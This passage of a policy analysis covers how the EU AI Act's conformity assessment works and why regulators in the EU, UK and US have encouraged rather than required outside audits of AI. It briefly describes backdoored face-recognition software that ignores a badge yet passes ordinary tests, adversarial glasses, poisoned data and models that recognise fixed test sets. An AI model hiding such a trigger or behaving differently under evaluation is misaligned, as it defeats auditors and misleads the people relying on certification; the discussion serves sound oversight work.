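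Most AI companies change their products too often to benefit from the rule for long. But it gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which is bad for security if it delays an improvement that would count as a significant change.

### The face-recognition system

Suppose another company sells software that compares faces in camera footage with a list of people banned from a stadium. This is remote biometric identification, which falls under point 1 of Annex III. Point 1 excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

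The company must go to a notified body unless it has fully followed the official standards or common specifications. If the Commission accepts a standard with a restriction, the notified body only has to assess the restricted part.

The company can choose any notified body designated for this kind of system. But if it is selling to the police, to immigration or asylum authorities, or to an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A public official then checks the system before the state uses it, which is closer to the American approach to medical devices.

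Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessment begins with the quality management system. The company sends the notified body its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each one. The company also declares that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. The assessors decide whether the procedures meet Article 17 and give their reasons. For security, they would look at how the company plans its attack tests, who can change the software and what happens when a customer reports a flaw.

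The notified body then examines the technical documentation for the face-recognition software. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data if it needs them. It could check whether the test photographs include enough older people, people with dark skin and badly lit faces to support the company's claimed accuracy.

If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. However, it can accept a convincing report on an attack without trying the attack. For example, an attacker might wear glasses with a printed pattern that makes facial recognition software mistake one person for another. An independent security tester would normally start by trying such an attack.

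The notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and made a reasoned request, subject to the law on trade secrets. In principle, it can see far more than the outside evaluators of frontier AI in 2025, most of whom could only send a model questions. But leaving this access until last can make some threats harder to detect. If someone has trained the software to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge, it will pass ordinary tests, and the assessors may never find a reason to ask for the model.

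After its assessment, the notified body either issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and the provider can renew it after another assessment.

During that time the notified body must audit the company periodically, though Annex VII does not set an interval. The auditors can enter the premises where the company develops and tests its software, and can run more tests. The company has to report any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new assessment.

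### The diagnostic device

A program that marks possible tumours on breast scans is a medical device. Because a missed tumour can do serious harm, EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess the program. That requirement also makes the program high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker follows the medical device procedure, during which the same notified body can check whether the program meets the AI requirements.

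The amendment expanded this combined assessment. The notified body must now assess the quality management system against the AI Act as well as medical device law, and return for periodic audits. The manufacturer can combine the procedures required by both laws in one quality management system. Annex VII's rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model also apply. A program that is part of a regulated product and also falls into an Annex III category, such as one in a medical device that sorts emergency patients, follows the product's procedure.

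For devices in the middle risk classes, it is unclear whether a notified body must examine the technical documentation of every AI system. The product procedure lets it examine the files of a sample of devices, but Annex VII requires it to examine the AI system's technical documentation. A recital in the original AI Act favours sampling, since it states that the AI requirements should not change the logic or structure of the product procedure. If that reading prevails, some diagnostic programs will go on sale before any outsider has read their files.

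By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical device law already covers cybersecurity, so Article 15 is an obvious candidate, though the Commission must not lower the overall level of protection. In December 2025 it proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements, but the July amendment did that only for machinery.

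### What the German accreditors found

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the assessment procedures in the product laws that Article 43 relies on and compared them with Annex VII. They published on 17 July 2026, a week before the final amendment appeared in the Official Journal, so they discuss the Commission's earlier proposal, and some of the problems they found no longer exist.

Their main objection still holds. AI that performs a safety function in a product is high-risk only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment. Lawmakers wrote most of those laws without AI in mind, so a product that seemed harmless enough for self-assessment can still be self-assessed even if its new AI component makes it more dangerous.

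Jacobs and colleagues give custom-made medical devices as an example. Suppose a company writes diagnostic software for one patient, and an error could kill that patient. Medical device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment, unless they are class III implants. The AI in the software therefore isn't high-risk under the product route, and none of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the amendment did not make one.

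The amendment narrowed the product route by excluding products that need a third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This seems sensible, since a toy's radio signal has little to do with how dangerous its AI is. But the amendment doesn't add any products that the old test wrongly left out.

The amendment also helps settle whether AI counts as high-risk in products whose makers can avoid a notified body by following standards. A literal reading of the AI Act might exclude this AI, because outside assessment isn't strictly compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it should count as high-risk, since part of Article 43 would otherwise have no purpose. The EU's recitals now support that position by describing such products as containing high-risk AI, even though their makers can still assess themselves.

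Their other major criticism was that some procedures, such as modules B and C, never examine the manufacturer's quality management system. These procedures are poorly suited to programs that change as they learn or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because a single inspection shows little about how the manufacturer will deal with new faults. The amendment largely fixed this by requiring an assessment of the quality management system and periodic audits.

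The Commission's proposal would have added the audit of the quality management system but deleted the rules on examining and testing the AI system itself. A product under module H, in which a notified body approves the maker's quality system instead of each product, could have passed without anyone outside the company examining its AI. Jacobs and colleagues warned about this, and the final law keeps both the audit and the rules on examination and testing.

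Even so, the notified body has to test the AI only if it is dissatisfied with the manufacturer's own tests. The new rules on quality audits are also written for cases involving a notified body, and Article 43 doesn't specify who performs the audits when a manufacturer lawfully assesses itself. Presumably the manufacturer does, in which case nobody outside the company has to audit it.

### Why machinery is different

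Until July 2026, AI in machinery came under the same part of the AI Act as AI in medical devices. The amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also lists cars and aircraft. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 43 is not one of them.

AI in machinery can still count as high-risk, but its requirements will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules to that regulation reflecting the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15 and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

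According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Machinery Regulation also requires a third party to assess machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning for a safety function. A notified body would have to assess a factory robot that keeps learning how to avoid people. A robot whose safety software stopped learning before it left the manufacturer might not need this assessment, depending on how authorities interpret "self-evolving".

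The learning robot's maker can choose modules B and C, which include no audit of its quality management system. The amendment's remedy is in Article 43, so it does not apply to the robot. Whether an outsider will audit the maker's procedures depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

### When cybersecurity follows another law

The amendment added Article 42(3) to the AI Act for systems that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers. Such a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system and its manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that the system achieves the protection Article 15 requires.

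The declaration matters most for AI. A company that secures its login page and updates but ignores poisoned data has not shown what Article 15 requires. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness. It was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Union says lawmakers repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

Of the three example systems, only the face-recognition software is likely to benefit, if customers install it on their own computers. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices and probably doesn't cover the CV-screening tool, which recruiters use as an online service through a browser. The face-recognition company may still need a notified body. Article 42(3) treats the security requirement as met, but the choice of procedure depends on whether the company has applied the standards.

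The Cyber Resilience Act makes the procedure stricter for some AI systems. If a product belongs to one of that act's "important" or "critical" classes and the act requires an outside assessment, an outsider must assess the product's security, even if the AI Act lets the manufacturer assess everything else through internal control.

### When the AI Office is in charge

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the new Article 75(1e), it is also responsible for some third-party assessments before a system goes on sale. It supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. It also supervises systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

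The provision will mostly affect biometric systems, because the other systems in Annex III need no third-party assessment. It would apply, for example, if a frontier developer built an emotion-recognition service for market researchers on its own model and had no complete set of standards to follow. If the same developer sold a CV-screening tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would carry out the conformity assessment itself.

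The European Union requires the Commission to entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the AI Office's own staff won't normally do it. If a notified body does the job badly, the Commission can take the work away immediately. This arrangement removes part of the conflict of interest in ordinary assessments, where the provider can look for a lenient notified body, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

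### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission proposed linking the new start to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, which will arrive whether or not the standards are ready:

- 2 December 2027: the requirements begin for Annex III systems, including the CV-screening tool and the face-recognition software.
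- 28 January 2028: notified bodies that already work under product laws must have applied for designation under the AI Act if they want to assess high-risk AI.
- 2 August 2028: the requirements begin for AI in regulated products, including the diagnostic program.

CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards. The most important one for security is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It should turn Article 15's general list of attacks into requirements that a company can test against. The "pr" marks a draft, so following it does not yet give a provider the presumption of conformity.

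If the security standard is late, the CV company has less guidance and a greater risk of a dispute with the authorities. The face-recognition company has the same problems and could also have to undergo an outside assessment, even if every other standard were ready.

Another draft, prEN 18285, covers the assessment itself. VDE, a German engineering association, describes it as a framework with phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. It should help different notified bodies reach the same verdict on the same system, which is difficult while the law requires only "adequate tests".

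Notified bodies are not ready either. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, a short news item that still gives August 2026 as the deadline, reports that the German testing company DEKRA is the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. But a member state must also designate DEKRA before it can issue certificates under the AI Act, so the report doesn't show that the EU has its first notified body for AI.

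Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected the designation procedures to begin only in early 2027, once the EU and national governments had adopted the necessary rules. The two accounts are compatible, since accreditation usually comes before designation. An entry for the AI Act in NANDO, the Commission's public register of notified bodies, confirms that a body has been designated. The codes in the entry also matter, because a notified body may assess only the types of AI that its designation covers. For the stadium software, the body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for machine learning on images and video.

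In October 2025, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had warned that a shortage of notified bodies could hinder the AI Act. Team-NB's members are not neutral, because they would profit from the assessments and want an easy designation process. But they went through a similar process under the medical device law, where certification took 13 to 18 months on average in 2022. At that pace, the maker of a new diagnostic program would have to apply between February and July 2027 to have it on sale when the rules begin.

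The amendment makes this easier for regulated products. Notified bodies that already work under a product law can assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if their existing notification shows that they are independent and competent enough. They can also use a single application for both laws where the product law allows it.

It is unclear when this arrangement ends. The European Union's recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for regulated products begin. Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but doesn't state what a notified body may do while it waits for a decision. If the power does expire, a slow national authority could stop an experienced medical notified body from assessing AI just when manufacturers need it.

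Biometric systems have no such temporary arrangement, and their deadline comes eight months earlier. If there are no standards, common specifications or designated notified bodies for them by 2 December 2027, the stadium company will have no ordinary legal way to launch a new product.

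## Why have regulators encouraged outside assessment instead of requiring it?

EU lawmakers limited outside assessment of AI partly because they doubted that assessors were ready. Governments elsewhere have given this reason, among others, for letting companies decide whether to use outside assessors. Most of these reasons are somewhat convincing for a small firm that sells a CV-screening tool, but much less so for a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue. Politics also mattered, as bills in New York and California lost their audit requirements while lawmakers were negotiating them.

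### Inexperienced and scarce assessors

The EU's official reason appears in *Recital 125*, an explanatory note to the AI Act that the European Commission publishes online. Lawmakers accepted that the complexity of high-risk systems made third-party assessment important, but limited it "at least in an initial phase", citing certifiers' current experience in product safety and the different kind of risks AI brings. The Commission was blunter in the 2021 memorandum accompanying its proposal, writing that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated".

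A laboratory that tests boilers has no ready method for judging whether software rejects job applicants unfairly. Under the Act, the alternative is for the provider to assess its own software, and its staff may know even less. A notified body has to prove its competence before it can assess anything, while nobody checks the competence of the provider's engineers who approve the software. An incompetent outside assessor can still do more damage than an incompetent provider, because buyers give a certificate more weight than the provider's word.

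The argument that assessors lack experience is weakest for security. Specialists have broken into software on behalf of its owners for decades, and European laboratories already test whether smart cards can withstand skilled attackers. Lawmakers could have required outside assessment of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 and let providers assess the rest themselves. Assessors also gain experience by doing assessments, but they will get little practice in the seven Annex III areas that use internal control, and the Act sets no date for the initial phase to end.

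Another complaint is that there are too few assessors of any kind. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it had no common procedures, no professional rules for auditors and too few resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

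The British government's 2024 market study counted 524 UK firms that sold AI assurance, the British term for checking AI systems and reporting how far people can trust them. Only 84 specialised in it.

Whether that is enough depends on how many systems need checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the EU had 5,000 high-risk systems and each outside assessment took 60 working days. At 200 working days a year, checking every system once would occupy 1,500 assessors for a year. If ten frontier developers each needed 1,000 days of assessment, 50 assessors could do the work in a year. The gap between the two cases is realistic. A shortage of assessors that would make the EU's high-risk regime unworkable might be manageable for audits of the largest developers, and Illinois started with those developers in July 2026.

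Voluntary policy also helps keep assessors scarce. An audit firm will hesitate to train 50 people if its customers can cancel at any time. A legal requirement for outside assessment that starts in two or three years gives the firm a reason to hire. But lawmakers may misjudge how fast the profession can grow, as they seem to have done with medical devices.

### Unfinished standards

In its September 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, the British government judged it premature to accredit assurance firms or certify their methods while there were no agreed standards. It preferred to start with the skills of individual assessors, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

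The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that broadly favours outside assessment, concedes in its survey of American proposals, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The survey also finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

EU law nevertheless requires a notified body to assess face recognition systems when there is no standard. That seems right, even though outside assessment is harder to do well in that case. Compliance without a standard is a matter of judgement, and the provider shouldn't be the only judge of its own product.

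An auditor can also check whether a company keeps its own promises. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An earlier version would have made them hire an independent auditor every year to check that they did. Such audits have the weakness that Brundage and colleagues identified, since a company can pass by promising very little. Still, an auditor could report that a framework was too vague to check, which would give customers some useful information.

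### The danger of acting too early

A law that prescribes today's tests may force companies to keep using them after they stop working. In March 2024 Anthropic made a version of this argument, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The company expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement. But Anthropic thought it wasn't obvious which standards would suit the models of the time, and wanted industry and government to find out by building prototypes.

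Later events partly support this. A statute written that spring might well have required testing models from outside with fixed sets of questions, and such tests now reveal less because models often recognise them.

By June 2026 Anthropic had changed its position and no longer argued for waiting because the right methods were unknown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should go through compulsory testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail. He wanted a qualified third party to test large models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, since it already works with outside evaluators and complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't.

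Lawmakers can also require an audit without prescribing its methods, as EU product law does by leaving the details to standards. For AI, the standards committees would have to work much faster than they do now.

A related worry is that an audit may give false comfort. California's lawmakers guarded against this in SB 813, a September 2026 law on organisations that assess AI. According to the text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), the state must announce prominently that publishing its criteria for assessors does not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. These precautions are sensible for compulsory audits too, but a voluntary audit may mislead people more because the company usually chooses the scope and can withhold a bad report.

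### Cost and secrets

When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the price of an average system worth about €170,000. The estimate predates the standards, so the true figure could be much higher. Much of the cost is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on smaller suppliers. A €20,000 assessment takes 10% of the revenue from a product that earns €200,000 a year, but 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns €100 million.

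Lawmakers can limit the cost to small firms without giving up on outside checks. The AI Act requires conformity assessment fees to be reduced in proportion to a small firm's size. American bills on frontier AI put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At that threshold, the $1 million minimum that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderate-assurance audit is 0.2% of revenue. Cost can therefore explain why the EU doesn't require an outside assessment of the CV company, but not why a regulator would exempt a developer as large as OpenAI.

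The state has costs too. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports an official estimate that an early version of the state's scheme for enrolling AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final version lets the state charge auditors an annual fee.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve with money. The British roadmap lists limited access to information as one of the main obstacles to good assurance, because companies worry that sharing it could compromise their trade secrets and security. EU lawmakers had a similar concern when they allowed notified bodies to access a trained model only as a last resort.

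Safeguards such as company-issued laptops reduce the danger, and a legal duty could reduce it further by exposing all companies equally. When access is voluntary, the first company to open its files takes a risk that its rivals avoid. A statute can also punish auditors who leak documents or store them carelessly. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 813, cybersecurity lapses are a factor to consider when suspending an assessor. Access would still carry risks, and it would be bad policy to require copies of model weights to be spread among a dozen small audit firms.

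### Fear of losing investment

Governments are more open about wanting to avoid burdensome regulation than about their other reasons for not requiring outside assessment. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises an executive order of 2 June 2026 whose goals included promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation of AI. The order created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasts this order with President Biden's earlier one, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but not to hire an outside auditor.

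California Governor Gavin Newsom used similar language about SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) reports his view that the law would regulate large models without hurting the state's homegrown industry.

A developer can escape a rule that applies only to local companies by moving its headquarters, but it gains much less by moving if the rule covers everyone who sells in the market, as the AI Act does. Few developers would give up customers in California or Europe to avoid an audit. The two largest American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not now threatening to move, and both publicly supported the Illinois bill that made audits compulsory. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

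Smaller developers and companies that build on other people's models are more exposed. They may also face different rules in each state. TechNet told the California committee that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of outside verification, and that their definitions of best practice could be technically incompatible. This is a good argument for one national rule but a weaker one for having no rule, although the federal government has so far offered only voluntary schemes.

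### What disappeared in the bargaining

The original bill for the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, required large developers to retain auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a legislative consultancy. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, listed third-party review of their safety plans among four things that AI labs needed to do.

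According to MultiState, lawmakers removed the audit duty by amendment before Governor Kathy Hochul proposed her changes. If that order is right, her rewrite left out a duty that was already gone. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53. The compromise dropped a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In the replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature gives greater transparency as its intent. A later bill in the state legislature would restore a yearly check by a "third party verifier".

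SB 53 also lost its audit requirement before Newsom signed it. According to the California committee's analysis, version 94 of the bill required an annual outside audit, gave auditors access to any materials they reasonably needed, and required the results to be sent to the attorney general. Route Fifty attributes the significant changes in the bill to pressure from wealthy AI developers. It doesn't single out the audit requirement, so that pressure is a likely but unproven reason for its removal.

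Two facts count against a purely technical explanation. A panel of experts that Newsom had convened recommended third-party assessment. Lawmakers also repeatedly removed audit provisions from very different bills, including one on companion chatbots that became law in 2025 and another on bias in health care.

The committee still preferred the trade associations' explanation that auditing lacked professional rules. But the associations gave that explanation in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and regulate their conduct. They may have thought the bill too weak to create a real profession, or companies facing an audit may not have wanted the obstacle removed. The committee isn't neutral either, because its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1405.

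### "Shall", "should" and "endeavour"

Official texts on outside assessment can look alike until one reads the verbs.

| Text | Verb | Who is to do what |
|---|---|---|
| UK assurance roadmap (2025) | "will" | The government will bring together a group to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors |
| NTIA accountability report, United States (2024) | "should" | Federal agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk AI where needed |
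| AI Basic Act, South Korea (in force since January 2026) | "shall endeavour" | Companies offering high-impact AI shall endeavour to have it verified or certified beforehand |
| Guidelines on securing AI systems, Singapore (2024) | "should" | Organisations should protect AI systems from planning to retirement |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "will" | Companies that sign will have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions |

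The word "will" in the British roadmap binds only the government. The roadmap treats assurance as an industry to build as well as a safeguard, which helps explain why the government wanted to raise the quality of assurance before creating demand for it by law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advised the Biden White House, recommended in a report that federal agencies require outside assessment of high-risk AI models and systems. The NTIA also recommended guidelines for auditors, so it saw filling the gaps in standards as work to do alongside a mandate. No general federal requirement followed, and the report is now mostly of historical interest.

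South Korean law requires companies to try to get "high-impact" AI systems checked, but it doesn't require them to succeed and sets no fine for failing to try. High-impact AI covers uses that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. The same article directs government bodies to give certified products preference when they buy high-impact AI, which is likely to matter more than the duty to try.

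The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore addresses security most directly. Its guidelines and a longer companion guide to specific defences are voluntary because, the agency says, AI security is still developing and a defence suited to one system may be useless for another. Instead of setting requirements, Singapore has tried to gain experience through a 2025 pilot scheme that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Anthropic had recommended a similar approach, learning by prototype, a year earlier, though such a scheme attracts companies that already want testing.

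### How encouragement changes a company's incentives

In theory, a voluntary system could lead nearly every company to seek assessment. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this might happen. If companies can prove their quality cheaply, the best one will do so to stand out. Buyers then think less of the companies that stay silent, so the next best one proves its quality too, and so on until only the worst stays silent.

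Several of the theory's assumptions don't hold for AI assessment. Assessments are expensive, buyers can't easily tell a thorough one from a superficial one, and many buyers never ask for one. A company can also commission several reports and publish only the most favorable. Each measure regulators use to encourage assessment is meant to address one of these problems.

**Public procurement** gives companies a financial reason to get an outside assessment. Suppose the CV company expects €200,000 in profit from a government contract and an assessment costs €40,000. The assessment pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A small preference in the scoring may not be enough, but requiring an assessment to qualify would be. Procurement rules affect only companies that want public customers. California has tightened its oversight of AI vendors seeking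 state contracts, who must address risks such as bias and harmful content (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), but this is a weaker requirement than having to hire an outside assessor.

An insurer that must pay for an AI system's failures has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment, and it can offer a lower premium after a favorable one. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer uses this wording has to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. But insurers have little data on AI losses, and no policy could cover the worst accidents that frontier developers describe.

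**Legal safe harbours** reduce a company's liability if it passes an assessment. They strongly encourage companies to get assessed, but also to find the most lenient assessor and do only the minimum. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The final law provides only that an audit is relevant evidence. This helps a careful company somewhat, but a company that suspects it has problems may avoid an audit because a claimant could use the findings.

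**Registers of auditors** give assessors a reason to resist clients who want a kinder conclusion, because auditors who give in could lose the right to work. Buyers can also use a register to exclude impostors quickly. A register doesn't increase demand for audits by itself, and people may place too much trust in a listing that only shows an auditor is qualified on paper.

**Codes of practice** offer companies that sign them easier dealings with the regulator. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to models rather than to high-risk systems. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards. The Act lets providers do this internally, but the code adds outside evaluators. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties, while one that refuses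 has to convince the Commission another way. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026, so this advantage now matters more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code promise that qualified independent evaluators will test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looks for evaluators early and finds nobody suitable. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that finds no suitable evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

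The second exception responds to the complaint that assessors are scarce while keeping the rule in place, but it also gives companies an incentive to set requirements that no assessor can meet. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and versions with fewer safeguards, which is more access than most evaluators had in 2025.

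### California's laws on assessors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The two laws regulate AI assessors but do not require AI developers to use them.

SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for granting the status and procedures for revoking it. An applicant has to show its qualifications and propose its own metrics and methods. A designated organization may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding.

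The more ambitious July draft would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for companies that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance and transport. Under the final law, the agency instead convenes working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The working groups probably bring in more expertise, but this approach leaves California without an official set of tests, the gap the trade associations had complained about.

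The law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit before developing or selling AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

AB 1405 is stricter, but only towards auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit. They must sign and date their reports, avoid financial ties that could impair their judgement, and wait until the audit ends before seeking a job with the audited company. An earlier version also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but this ban does not appear in the official summary of the final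 law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the duties because California's accountancy board already supervises them.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a red team hired to attack the CV tool would not have to register unless its work was part of such an audit. The register may therefore miss much of the security testing that buyers care about most.

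Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more audits being required or expected. That is plausible, since registered auditors and published criteria will already be in place if the legislature later compels developers to use them.

### The White House accord

The federal government made its own attempt three weeks later, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

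Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document. It provides that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
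2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The design resembles the way large companies handle financial risk. The fourth layer improves on many private assessments because managers find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to independent directors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. As reported, though, the terms don't mention the theft of model weights, so an auditor could cover all of them without checking who can copy the model.

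The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though its text allows that the measures may eventually belong in law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures.

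It contained no dates, but the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments.

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
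|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance |

Six of the largest AI companies expect to find an auditor within four weeks. Either suitable auditors are less scarce than the trade associations claimed, or the companies will accept less than those associations demanded. METR and Accenture already work inside Anthropic, so the commitment may change little there.

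The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed criteria for their work. The reported commitments don't specify how much the auditors may see, how long they will have or whether they may publish their findings. The White House has announced no penalty for companies that break these commitments. Such companies would face embarrassment and perhaps more difficulty in Congress, and American regulators can sometimes punish a false public promise as deception.

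Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline on the list before any auditor had examined a model.

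## Where does the law now require outside audits of AI, and what do they cover?

Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, whereas the White House accord relies on companies to keep their word. California and New York already regulate these developers but don't require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The EU's AI Act will require notified bodies to assess some systems from December 2027. Older laws already require outside audits of hiring tools in New York City and of large online platforms in the EU, but the early results have been disappointing.

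### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", which is a company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. The company that sells the CV-screening tool is far too small to qualify, but the supplier of its language model might.

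A threshold based on computing power can miss the most capable models. If a developer builds an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, that model falls outside the definition. An auditor might then examine a company's older, more expensive model without having to examine a newer, more capable one. The capability-based definition that Brundage and colleagues prefer would avoid this problem but would be harder to apply.

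The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

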